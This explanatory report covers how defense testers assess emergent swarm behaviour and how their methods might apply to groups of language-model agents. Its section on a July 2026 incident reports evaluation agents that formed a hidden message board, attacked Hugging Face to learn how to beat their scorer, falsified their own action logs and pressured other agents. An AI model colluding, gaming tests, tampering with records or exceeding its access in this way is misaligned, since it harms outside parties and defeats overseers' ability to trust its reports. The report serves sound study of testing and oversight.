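# Defense Test Methods for Emergent Swarm Behaviour and Their Use on Multi-Agent AI

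## What emergent swarm behaviour is and why defense testers find it hard

A swarm is a group of many agents, such as drones or ground robots, that coordinate through local interaction, without a central controller directing each one. Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from those interactions and is not written into any single agent's program. Armed forces want swarms because many cheap machines can cover more ground than one expensive machine, and the group can keep working after it loses members. Before a swarm goes into service, military testers have to show that it will behave acceptably, but most of their habits come from testing one aircraft or vehicle at a time.

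### Swarms, emergence and collective properties

Flocking is the standard example. In the 1980s Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics programmer, gave each bird in a simulation three rules: steer away from neighbours that are too close, turn toward the neighbours' average heading, and move toward their average position. Each bird reacts only to the birds near it, but they form a flock that turns together, even though the program has no instructions for the flock as a whole.

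SPIE's *Swarm Engineering*, an undated article from the optics and photonics society, reports a talk by John Sauter of the company SoarTech, who described simulated wolves hunting a moose using only two rules. Each wolf moves toward the moose and away from the other wolves, and as they close in they form a ring around it. Sauter's company came to such rules through factory scheduling, where an optimal central plan went out of date as soon as work began on the factory floor. Agents that follow local rules can adjust as conditions change, but engineers lose control from above. According to the article, they still have no reliable way to set the behaviour of individual drones that guarantees the behaviour of the swarm.

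To test whether a group flocks, a tester has to express flocking as a collective property, which is a measurable statement about the whole group. "Fewer than 10% of robots are stationary at any time" is an example of a collective property. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) describes a method for defining a behaviour this way. The tester records every agent's track, reduces the tracks to a few summary numbers, such as average speed or the group's centre, and sets the range of those numbers that counts as the behaviour. The group shows the behaviour for as long as its numbers stay in that range, and it can show several behaviours at once.

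Their worked example is milling, in which agents circle a common centre. It uses two numbers. One is average speed, which must be above zero. The other is "circliness":

(distance of the farthest agent from the centre − distance of the nearest) ÷ distance of the nearest

A perfect ring has a circliness of zero. Real robots whose distances from the centre range from 10 to 12 metres would score 0.2, so a tester has to decide the highest score that still counts as milling. Speed and circliness also can't distinguish milling from a ring of drones flying straight ahead in formation, which has a speed above zero and a circliness of zero.

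Researchers do not agree on which groups count as swarms. Vega and Nowzari offer three candidates: the more than 75,000 rubber ducks put into the river at an annual race in Chicago, a light show in which drones form the picture of a bird, and a murmuration of starlings. Most people reject the ducks and accept the starlings, but they disagree about the light show. Engineers tend to look at the result, and they see several hundred drones successfully coordinating to form a bird. Biologists and psychologists look at how the picture came about and say the drones are not a swarm. Vega and Nowzari also define a swarm by the process that generates its behaviour, and they argue that whether an observer calls a group a swarm depends on what the observer knows about that process. Other researchers hold that emergence becomes objective, even measurable, once the observer's scope and resolution are fixed.

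Vega and Nowzari use the philosopher Mark Bedau's three grades of emergence. In nominal emergence, the link between the parts and the whole is plain, as in a clock. In weak emergence, the whole clearly comes from the parts, but it is hard to see how they produce it, as in a flock of starlings. In strong emergence, the whole cannot be reduced to its parts, and the usual candidate is consciousness.

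Defense testers deal with weak emergence, and how the behaviour is produced matters more to them than what it is called. If a central computer scripts every drone's path in a light show, the show is not a swarm in the sense defined above, and its testers can compare the flight with the script. Testers of a flock have no script to use. When the flock follows a new set of rules, they are in roughly the position described by a common view that Vega and Nowzari repeat, that the only way to learn what an emergent system will do is to "press play and find out". This is too strong as a general rule, because anyone who has seen Reynolds's three rules at work will expect the flock the next time.

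### How the military tests a system

Test and evaluation, or T&E, is the defense discipline of planning tests, running them and judging from the results whether a system is fit for use. It includes verification, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need in the real setting. The two are easily confused. Suppose a swarm is required to cover 95% of a search area within twenty minutes. Testers verify the swarm by measuring its coverage, and validate it by checking whether a rescue team using it in wind and bad radio conditions finds the missing people. The swarm can pass the coverage test and still be useless to the team if the requirement left out something that mattered.

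Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, and its results go back to them. Operational testing comes later, when ordinary troops use the system under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that DoDI 5000.89, the Pentagon's general instruction on testing, requires both, along with live fire testing. The instruction also calls for developmental testers to be involved while officials are still writing the requirements, so that they can check early whether each requirement is measurable and achievable. The guidebook says that this early involvement has often been minimal in practice, and that the gap is more serious for autonomous systems because engineers have to design the means of testing into them from the start.

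The manufacturer usually tests first, followed by independent government teams and then operational testers. Senior officials, not the testers, decide whether the system goes into service, weighing the test evidence against cost and military need.

### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

Autonomous weapons are also subject to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, as well as semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon that falls under its review process needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under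 secretary for research and engineering in that group.

The testing clauses, which the guidebook reprints, call for rigorous verification and validation and for realistic developmental and operational testing, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". An ordinary test plan lists the expected behaviours and checks each one, but testers can't list unanticipated behaviours in advance, so they have to search for them.

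Other clauses cover modifications made after the first operational tests. Any modification must be tested to confirm that it has not degraded critical safety features, and testers must identify any new operating state, or mode, of the weapon. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require the whole system to repeat operational testing. This is manageable for a single missile. In a swarm, however, a small change to one avoidance rule can alter what the group does without changing any drone's list of modes, so a tester who relies on that list could miss the effect.

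Operators also have to understand the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive requires an interface "readily understandable to trained operators" and training that covers the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions. Operators of a swarm have to understand how the whole group behaves, which even its designers may know only from trials.

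According to AGORA's copy of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. A swarm of unarmed scout drones therefore falls outside it, although the Department of Defense guidebook recommends the directive's principles as good practice for all autonomous systems.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that tasks the Pentagon with rewriting the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The memorandum set a 90-day deadline. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would protect troops and civilians under any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". Gallego (2026) also warns that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded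 systems into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths, to turn host countries against American bases. By mid-June officials were hurrying to meet the deadline, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 90 days ended in early September, so anyone planning a test now needs to check whether a new version has replaced the January 2023 text described above.

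### Why testing one drone is not enough

Swarms are hard to test partly because the number of pairs of agents grows much faster than the number of agents. A group of n agents contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 10 drones make 45 pairs, 50 make 1,225, and 100 make 4,950. Testers don't have to check every pair separately, since identical drones make identical pairs and each drone reacts only to its neighbours at any moment. But testing only pairs would miss behaviour that appears when three or four drones interact.

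The number of cases also grows with the modes each drone can be in. If each drone can be searching, following, avoiding, returning or landed, and the tester tracks which drone is in which mode, a group of ten has 5^10, or nearly 9.8 million, combinations, even before counting the drones' positions. The surroundings multiply the cases again. Six conditions, such as wind, light and radio interference, at three levels each give 729 settings. Ten flights in each setting make 7,290 flights, and each flight requires the whole swarm, its crew and its stretch of airspace.

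A larger budget would ease the arithmetic, but testers would still face the problem that every agent can meet its own requirement while the group fails to meet the requirement set for it. Suppose each drone must stop when another comes within five metres and wait until the way is clear. A tester flies a second drone towards one of them, sees it stop, and records a pass. Now forty such drones enter a narrow street, twenty from each end. The leaders meet and stop, the drones behind them stop in turn, and the way never clears. All forty are obeying their rule, and an engineer who inspected any one of them would find no fault, but the swarm has failed the requirement that fewer than 10% of its members be stationary at any time.

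A swarm can also perform better than results for single drones suggest. It may finish its task after a third of its members have crashed, because the others closed the gaps. So a tester cannot treat single-drone results even as a cautious estimate for the group. They may overstate or understate the group's performance, and only evidence about the group can show which.

### How testers came to describe the problem

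Systems engineers Ferreira, Valerdi and colleagues (2010), writing on unmanned and autonomous systems for the Pentagon's test community, warned that testers would have to consider emergent properties, "particularly those that are unplanned and undesired". They expected the problem to grow as the services tested several autonomous systems together in joint exercises.

Three years later, in *Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Robot Systems*, Giampapa (2013) claimed that testers can quantitatively assure the future performance of a robot team to an acceptable degree of confidence. They can show that a behaviour is possible and also estimate how likely it is. Giampapa, of the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, was criticising what he saw as defeatism among testers. In his account, the prevailing view was that assuring a team of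 robots took too much labour and that the results applied only to those robots on that mission, so testers should not do it or should leave it to somebody with a lot of money.

His example was mine clearing. The analysts divided the ground into cells and modelled each robot as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. A program then computed the team's chance of covering every cell without blowing up or missing a mine. The analysts compared two ways of organising the team. In one, each robot clears its own cells independently. In the other, the robots travel together behind a leader that does all the work, and a follower takes over if an explosion disables the leader.

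A commander could use these results. Skill at detecting mines mattered more to success than skill at defusing them. The chance of success was highest with five robots and nearly as high with three. With good detectors and the follow-the-leader plan, two robots were enough. The team then planned physical trials with Kilobots, very small and simple robots, to see whether measurements of single robots could predict how many to send on a mission.

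The claim holds only if the team's members are independent of one another, or nearly so, because the prediction for the team is built from measurements of its members. Giampapa states this condition openly and advises analysts to design their models to maximise independence. He lists the robots' physical and computational interactions with each other among the things that are unknown or hard to characterise, but emergent behaviour comes from exactly those interactions. Both of his mine-clearing plans keep them to a minimum, since the robots either work apart or queue behind a leader. He adds that complete independence is not always necessary, because some interactions hardly affect the mission. That is reasonable, though someone has to find out which interactions those are. His slides make a good case that quantitative assurance works for an orderly team, but they do not establish whether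 it works for a dense flock, a much harder case in which every member continually reacts to its neighbours.

The Pentagon's own effort moved slowly. Its developmental testing office sponsored a first workshop in 2015 to identify the challenges of testing autonomous systems, and others in 2019 and 2022 to collect lessons and good practice, according to the *Autonomous Systems* page of the Department of War (a name the Department of Defense has also used since September 2025). The Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques Center of Excellence (STAT COE), which advises military programs on test design, leads the follow-up work. It gathers experience from NASA, industry and universities and helps individual programs apply it. The office planned to publish a guidebook in 2024, but the guidebook appeared in September 2025.

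The guidebook is mainly for the government's independent developmental testers. The difficulties it lists include requirements for autonomous behaviour, which are often untestable or inconsistent, and software that nobody can inspect, whose performance is unknown in any scenario the testers did not try. Another is that responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester when no human operator has continuous control. All of this applies to swarms, but none of the guidebook's chapter or section headings mentions swarms or emergence. The closest is a section on integration and interoperability. A team testing a swarm therefore has to adapt advice organised around a single autonomous system.

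The guidebook covers military systems that act independently and physically in the real world. It excludes commercial systems not intended for military use and "business systems and human decision aids that do not physically act", which matters for newer kinds of AI.

### Language-model agents

That boundary excludes most language-model agents. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a text-producing AI, chooses actions, uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and exchanges messages with people or other agents. The guidebook would cover an agent of this kind that steered a military drone, but not one that drafts supply orders. The exclusion keeps the document to a manageable length and implies no judgement on whether its methods would work on such agents. Developers now run these agents in groups. For example, one might plan a piece of software while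 others write the code and check it. Such a group can have emergent behaviour in the same sense as a flock, because what it does depends on the messages between its members and may not appear in any member's instructions. These groups do differ from drones in ways that affect testing. For instance, they interact more through language and shared files than through physical space.

Five kinds of method might carry over to multi-agent AI. Simulation campaigns run the group many times in software and search for runs that go wrong. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the group can never reach a forbidden state, or computes how likely it is to do so. Field trials test real machines outdoors. Fault injection makes some agents fail on purpose to see what the rest do. Because testing will miss some problems, runtime assurance adds a trusted monitor that overrides an agent about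 to cross a safety limit. All of these methods require someone to first write down what the group must and must not do, which is harder for a team of agents that drafts reports than for one that sweeps a field for mines.

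## How groups of language-model agents differ from drone swarms

Swarm testers developed their methods on machines that are simple when taken one at a time. That simplicity lets them simulate a swarm thousands of times, or prove something about a mathematical model of it. They rarely state it as a condition, because most drones and robots come close enough to meeting it. Written out, the assumptions are roughly these:

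- Each agent follows a few short rules, which stay fixed during a mission.
- The members are interchangeable, so a tester can count how many drones are searching and ignore which ones they are.
- The agents exchange a small set of message types that the tester knows in advance.
- Each agent has a finite internal state that is small enough to write down, such as a mode, a position and a battery level.
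- Agents can sense, signal and move only so far and so fast, which limits how quickly trouble spreads.
- An agent behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it.
- One test run has no effect on another, so a hundred runs count as a hundred pieces of evidence.
- The version that testers examine is the version that goes into service.

No real swarm meets all of these conditions exactly. Batteries age at different rates, and engineers patch software between trials. But a tester can usually measure such departures and allow for them. Language-model agents depart much further from the conditions, though how far depends partly on how developers build the group.

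### Flocking by prompt

The closest thing to a direct comparison is an experiment by Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025). *LLM-Powered Swarms* implements two classic swarm algorithms, each once in ordinary code and once with a language-model prompt in place of each rule. The algorithms are Boids, Reynolds's flocking program, and ant colony optimisation, which finds short routes by imitating ants. Simulated ants leave a chemical trail, or pheromone, on the routes they take, later ants favour the stronger trails, and the trails gradually evaporate. The language-model versions use an OpenAI framework called Swarm.

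In the language-model version of Boids, each simulated bird needed three prompts per step, one for each of Reynolds's rules. Three birds, five steps and 30 trials came to 1,350 prompts. The ordinary code finished all 30 trials in 3.53 seconds, while the language-model version took 1,054 seconds, about 300 times as long. The language-model birds also scored lower on staying together and keeping their distance, and their results varied more from trial to trial.

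Rahman and colleagues attribute the variation to loose wording, such as an instruction to "move slightly" toward the other birds. In ordinary code, "slightly" is a number, so anyone who reads the code knows the rule. A prompt shows only what the programmer asked for, and the reader has to run the model to find out what it does. The prompt is short and fixed, but the rule the agent follows is spread through the model's billions of parameters.

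In a simulation where ants chose between two routes over 18 rounds, the language-model ants took the shorter route every time in the last phase, while ants run by ordinary code took it 73% of the time. But the researchers' prompt told the model to explore early and settle on the better route late, and the ordinary code had no such schedule. Under an earlier prompt without the schedule, the model did not explore at all. The ordinary ants also caught up when given more rounds, taking the shorter route about 98% of the time by round 200. They finished all 30 trials of 500 rounds in just over ten seconds, while the language-model ants needed 27 minutes for their 18 rounds.

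The Boids run used only three birds, too few to make much of a flock, and faster models would reduce the factor of 300. Even so, the run averaged nearly 0.8 seconds per prompt, and a drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover about 8 metres in that time. Rahman and colleagues suggest having a language model set the strategy and conventional code avoid collisions.

### Whether such groups are swarms at all

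Rahman and colleagues give reasons both for and against calling their groups of language-model agents swarms. The agents keep no memory between calls, respond only to the input they receive and have no leader, yet together they produce flocking. But a swarm should be able to grow without needing many more resources, and theirs cannot. Their agents also do not correspond to individual birds or ants. Each agent carries out a rule, and one of them evaporates the pheromone, which is a process in the ants' surroundings.

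La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, are more sceptical about the field as a whole. In many of the systems they reviewed, a central program called an orchestrator passes text from one model to the next in an order the developer has fixed. They found only 22 works on agents acting at their own pace, in a literature that one list puts at more than 1,400 papers. They also report industry's reply that an orchestrator is enough for most jobs and that simple designs work better. If so, many of these groups are not swarms in the sense used here, because they have a central controller. This helps testers, who can treat such a group more like one program with several parts.

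Other groups of language-model agents are more like drone swarms. *SwarmSys* (2025) describes agents that organise themselves without central control, using a reinforcement scheme modelled on pheromones. It reports that they beat strong baselines on reasoning tasks but need more communication. Timing is also less of a difference than it was. Developers in 2025 mostly chose to make agents take turns, but according to *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026), current models can handle several sub-tasks at once and react to new events without special training.

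Part of the disagreement is over whether the members of a swarm must be simple. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "swarm agents" for many simple agents whose collective behaviour goes beyond their individual reasoning, as opposed to a few complex ones. Language-model agents are individually complex, so no number of them would meet that definition. The definition used here does not require simple members, but most of the test methods do, so they may not work on a group that meets it.

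### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own task. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest public account of how they behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

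Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the way the task demands. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in an internal service that supplied software packages to all of them. Late on 8 July, one agent left a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that 93% of the tasks discussed on this message board came from the hardest 22%.

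The group spent most of its effort trying to get the automated scorer to accept answers that the agents had not earned. They had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer reached in an unintended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents passed the mistake on to newcomers, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the check.

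Nobody appointed a leader. An agent that named itself PHASEONE[big] took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and it had a much larger budget left. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from roughly 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July as other coordinators took over. They warn that these figures are uncertain because they combine two ways of counting assignments. Of 30 randomly chosen agents they followed, nine had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. A flock has no member like this, but sending 10% of assignments is still far from central control.

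The incident doesn't show whether the group depended on its coordinators. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis had ranked as the main coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply. But many ordinary members stopped too, for reasons the investigators could not establish, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of the coordinators.

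The agents also made rules for each other. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to keep others from interfering with shared work, and assigned jobs to named owners. When a file that one team needed disappeared and its owner was silent, a teammate announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file from its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked it. Another agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after a second agent vetoed it as social engineering. At other times the rules had little effect. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step and then went ahead. Others complained that somebody had overwritten their work despite a HOLD. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 began signing messages cryptographically.

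### Members, messages, memory and reach

These agents were nearly identical by a drone tester's standards. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on one internal research model, and almost all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Within hours they were no longer interchangeable, because they had different tasks and budgets and had read different messages. Some became recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances of passing. Counting the busy agents would have missed this. Testers also cannot rely on the roles that developers assign. La Malfa and colleagues describe a two-agent system in which the agents sometimes swapped roles by accident.

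Drones mostly exchange data such as position and heading, while language-model agents usually exchange free text, which can be ambiguous. La Malfa and colleagues note that "a car is coming" may be information, a warning or an order. Older multi-agent systems avoided this problem with structured languages in which the sender declares the type of each message. The agents in the July incident partly did the same by adopting standard openings for questions, answers and results, but no tester could have listed these beforehand. An agent created the first personal mailbox on 9 July, but it never received a message. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied it. Developers can require fixed formats, as La Malfa and colleagues recommend, but they can't enforce them in channels they don't know about.

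An agent's internal state is finite, because a model reads a limited amount of text made of tokens, or word fragments, from a fixed vocabulary, but there are too many possible states to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text of only 1,000 tokens can take 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, different forms, far more than the count for the ten drones in the earlier example. Many of the transcripts from July ran to millions of tokens. Some of the group's memory was also stored outside the agents, in notes on the board that outlasted whoever wrote them. Even a tester who knew the exact state could not be sure of the next action, because many models give varying answers to the same input even with their randomness setting at zero.

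A drone can warn only the drones within radio range, and a disturbance takes time to cross a swarm. On the message board, any agent could read what any other had posted. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another posted a working copy of the method. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack climbed from about 20% to over 90%, with most involved by the afternoon. But the board's main list grew so long that agents had trouble reading it, which is why they wanted mailboxes. Developers can also impose a limit similar to radio range by restricting which agents may contact each other, provided the restriction holds.

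### When separate runs become one group

OpenAI had set up its evaluation to measure individual agents. Each agent gets a task and passes or fails, and the score is the share that pass. This calculation requires the runs to be independent, as do the statistics of simulation campaigns. Once agents share messages, the score no longer describes either a single agent or the group, because one agent's pass may depend on the work of fifty others, and another may fail because it ran an experiment for the group's benefit.

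It could also mislead anyone using it to judge danger. Wijk and colleagues think that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, partly because some members were willing to sacrifice their own runs. But the group did not find a general way past the scorer during the study period, and the researchers could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the board, so an evaluator could have sampled a fair number of runs, found only solitary agents, and missed the group.

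Training also connected the runs. OpenAI traces notes between agents to training runs in May. In late June its security staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' heavy use of the package service brought it down on 4 July. OpenAI replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It resumed testing on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood what the agents' communication meant. The agents had built a new board by the next day.

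A tester can usually reset a drone swarm completely by clearing its memory and recharging its batteries. Here the messages were gone, but OpenAI had trained the main model during the months when the earlier boards existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. If it did, the model itself carried the influence of the old runs into the new ones, and isolating the containers from each other would not have removed it.

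The agents' behaviour also depended on the test. A drone's flight controller has no representation of being tested, but these agents reasoned at length about how OpenAI would grade them, and at least 20% of those studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. Evaluators normally treat the log as evidence about the agent, but about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small trials.

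None of this shows how the same models would behave in ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. Impossible tasks and very large budgets probably made the behaviour worse. Even so, OpenAI did not know for days that its agents formed a group. A swarm tester knows which drones are in the swarm, but someone evaluating language-model agents has to check whether the runs can affect each other before counting them as separate, and has to keep checking during the runs.

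### How investigators pieced it together

In a swarm trial, testers can record every drone's track against a common clock. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had to reconstruct a comparable record of the agents' activity afterwards, over six days at OpenAI's offices across three visits. They worked from about 1.2 million entries copied from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

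The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators found moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. To check the method, they hid known times and predicted them from the nearest remaining ones. The median error over about 139,000 such checks was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours. They also drew 100 messages at random and searched for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more, and concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the group's activity on the board.

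They did not have that coverage on the first two visits, when they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later found that those transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so they had written their early drafts without seeing most of what the group did.

The investigation had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, though the investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. There was so much text that they had to give most of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits supplied by OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One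 invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no instance of it misleading them, but could not rule it out. The main counts, such as 1,200 agents and 700 attackers, are probably about right, but the explanations of why particular agents acted as they did deserve more caution.

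The investigators also could not question the main model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it and restricted research access to it. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevents outside researchers from running the same group again with one thing changed, as a swarm tester would want to do. Commercial agents present a milder version of this problem when a developer replaces the model or rewrites a prompt after testing. Even if the developer kept both fixed, the group would still change. The July agents had no mailboxes on the first evening, but by the fifth day they had mailboxes, named owners and signed orders, without any change to the model.

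## Stating what a swarm must and must not do

Someone who wants robots to run a cloakroom might ask that they fetch coats quickly and keep out of people's way. Testers can't measure "out of people's way" until they restate it as a collective property that specifies a quantity to measure, a threshold, a time window, and the conditions in which the threshold applies.

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists such requirements for a swarm that stores and returns jackets at public events. One hazard it identifies is robots blocking critical paths. The requirement most directly related to this hazard is the earlier example, that fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary at any time. The full version counts only robots outside the delivery site and defines a robot as stationary if it has not moved for more than 10 seconds. Other requirements specify the operating conditions: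 a dry, smooth floor, a slope of at most 20 degrees, and no more than four boxes and robots per square metre.

These details affect whether the swarm passes. Without the 10 seconds, a robot that paused to let a guest go by would count against the swarm. Every robot waiting to hand over a jacket would also count against it if the delivery site were not exempt.

### Limits for one robot and limits for the group

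Each robot in the cloakroom swarm must also move at least once every 100 seconds when it is outside the delivery site. Testers have to check both this rule and the group limit, because a swarm can meet one and break the other. If all 50 robots in a swarm stop together for a minute, each one obeys its own rule, but 100% of the group is stationary. If one robot breaks down for an hour, it breaks its own rule, but only 2% of the group is stationary.

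Some limits apply to the swarm as a whole. For example, in 1,000 seconds of faultless operation, the robots may come within two metres of a human fewer than ten times in total. Nine robots could have one encounter each, but in a swarm of 90 only one robot in ten could. An engineer who set a separate limit for each robot would have to recalculate it whenever the swarm grew.

Such requirements are easy to get wrong. Abeywickrama and colleagues allow fewer than one high-impact collision in a faultless day, which means none. They then allow an increase of less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communications, but a percentage increase from zero is undefined. They also state the stationary limit twice, first as 10% and then as 20%. The second is presumably the worst-case limit, but they do not state when it applies. They offer the list only as examples, so a program could fix these slips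 before testing.

The Department of Defense guidebook describes a more basic difficulty, using the example of systems engineers who want a robot arm to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. If they specify the behaviour in detail, they may write conflicting requirements that forbid the arm to touch objects but also require it to grasp the tool. If they list the objects to avoid, the list will miss something that later enters the workspace. If they remove every requirement that seems untestable, the designer is left with little more than the general aim.

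The guidebook mainly advises engineers to state what the system should achieve and leave out how, unless the method itself matters. It also advises them to set measurable goals, look for conflicts between requirements, write down their assumptions about operating conditions, and define which decisions the machine makes. Stating goals rather than methods suits swarms well. For example, a limit on the share of stationary robots lets the designer choose any individual rules that keep the group moving.

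### The six stages of AERoS

AERoS is a process for gathering evidence that a swarm's emergent behaviour is safe. A team mostly from the University of Bristol adapted it from AMLAS, a University of York process for machine-learning components. The Pentagon guidebook also recommends AMLAS. In AERoS, safety work runs alongside development, and engineers go back to an earlier stage when they find a problem.

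| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements from the hazard analysis; descriptions of the surroundings, the robots and the intended group behaviour | Safety requirements for the swarm as a whole |
| 2. Safety requirements | The requirements from scoping | Measurable limits, checked by review and simulation |
| 3. Data management | The measurable limits | Rules for what data the tests must cover and what each robot may know; a test environment; metrics; a log of assumptions |
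| 4. Modelling the behaviour | The limits, data rules, test environment and metrics | Rules for individual robots that produce the intended group behaviour; a design log; first test results |
| 5. Verification | The limits, the robots' rules and a set of test scenarios | A log of which limits the swarm met |
| 6. Deployment | The verified rules, with the hazard-based requirements and descriptions from scoping | A log of expected differences between tests and real use; results from trials in realistic settings |

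The second and third stages contain much of what is specific to swarms. A large swarm often contains some broken robots, so the team writes separate limits for faultless operation, partial failure and the worst case. One requirement covers a swarm in which half the robots have motor faults in half their wheels. The data rules allow a robot to use another robot's data only when the two are within five metres of each other, so a designer can't improve the test results by giving every robot a map of the whole room.

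In the fifth stage, the choice of method depends on the requirement. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest physical or simulated tests for faulty wheels, whose motion is hard to capture in a formal model. For the stationary limit, they suggest a mathematical model of how long robots stay in each state.

The published evidence for the process is limited. A safety engineer reviewed the cloakroom requirements, and the team checked all but one of them in a simulation of a 4 m by 4 m laboratory, whereas the events it has in mind would have between 50 and 10,000 guests. The team acknowledges that it has not worked an example through all six stages, and the process does not yet cover robots that learn.

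### Linking a claim to evidence

At the end of each AERoS stage, the team fills in part of an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The team starts with a broad claim, such as that the swarm is safe in a public cloakroom, and divides it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it.

In the case for the blocked-path hazard, the claim might be that robots will not block the way out. The argument would be that robots can block it only by standing still, so a limit on stationary robots controls the hazard. The evidence would be position records from a trial in a closed storage area and from simulated runs, some with a tenth of the robots cut off from communications. A reader can trace the claim back to the records and see which step to challenge.

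The Department of Defense guidebook tells teams to look for such attacks, which it calls defeaters, and to answer them in the case. For example, four stationary robots in a swarm of 50 are 8% of the group, which is within the limit, but they can still block a doorway if they are all in it. The records may be accurate and the swarm may have met its requirement, but the claim is still false because the argument was wrong. A list of test results would have shown only a pass and missed this error. The team could respond by adding a limit on stationary robots near exits.

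Assurance cases take time to build and maintain, and they become hard to follow for a complex system. According to the guidebook, it is also difficult to say how much confidence the whole case deserves when parts of it rest on subjective judgement.

### What must never happen

Most of the cloakroom limits allow a small amount of what they restrict, but some events must never happen. In their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) use the term "negative requirement" for a statement of what a system must not do under any conditions. They write about uncrewed undersea vehicles, which are often out of contact with anyone who could intervene. Their examples include bans on entering restricted areas, limits on the authority to engage a target, and conditions that force the vehicle to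 abort, such as degraded sensors.

Fasano and Silva find that American defense programs acknowledge limits on a system's behavior in safety analyses and policy documents but rarely write them down as formal requirements. Program managers have no structured method for developing, tracing and testing such requirements. Acquisition reviews also assume that software will stay much the same after testing, but developers keep retraining AI models. Fasano and Silva propose tracing every "shall not" requirement to a specific hazard identified through safety analysis, risk assessment or legal review. Testers would then check each new version of the software against the same list of requirements. During missions, a separate program on the vehicle would enforce the list, a form of runtime assurance.

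The proposal comes from a review of published work, and Fasano and Silva did not test it on a vehicle. They also wrote it for single vehicles. For a swarm, whoever writes a ban has to decide whether it applies to each member or to the group. A ban on entering a harbour can apply to each drone, but a ban on blocking the harbour's only exit has to apply to the group, because no single drone could block the exit alone.

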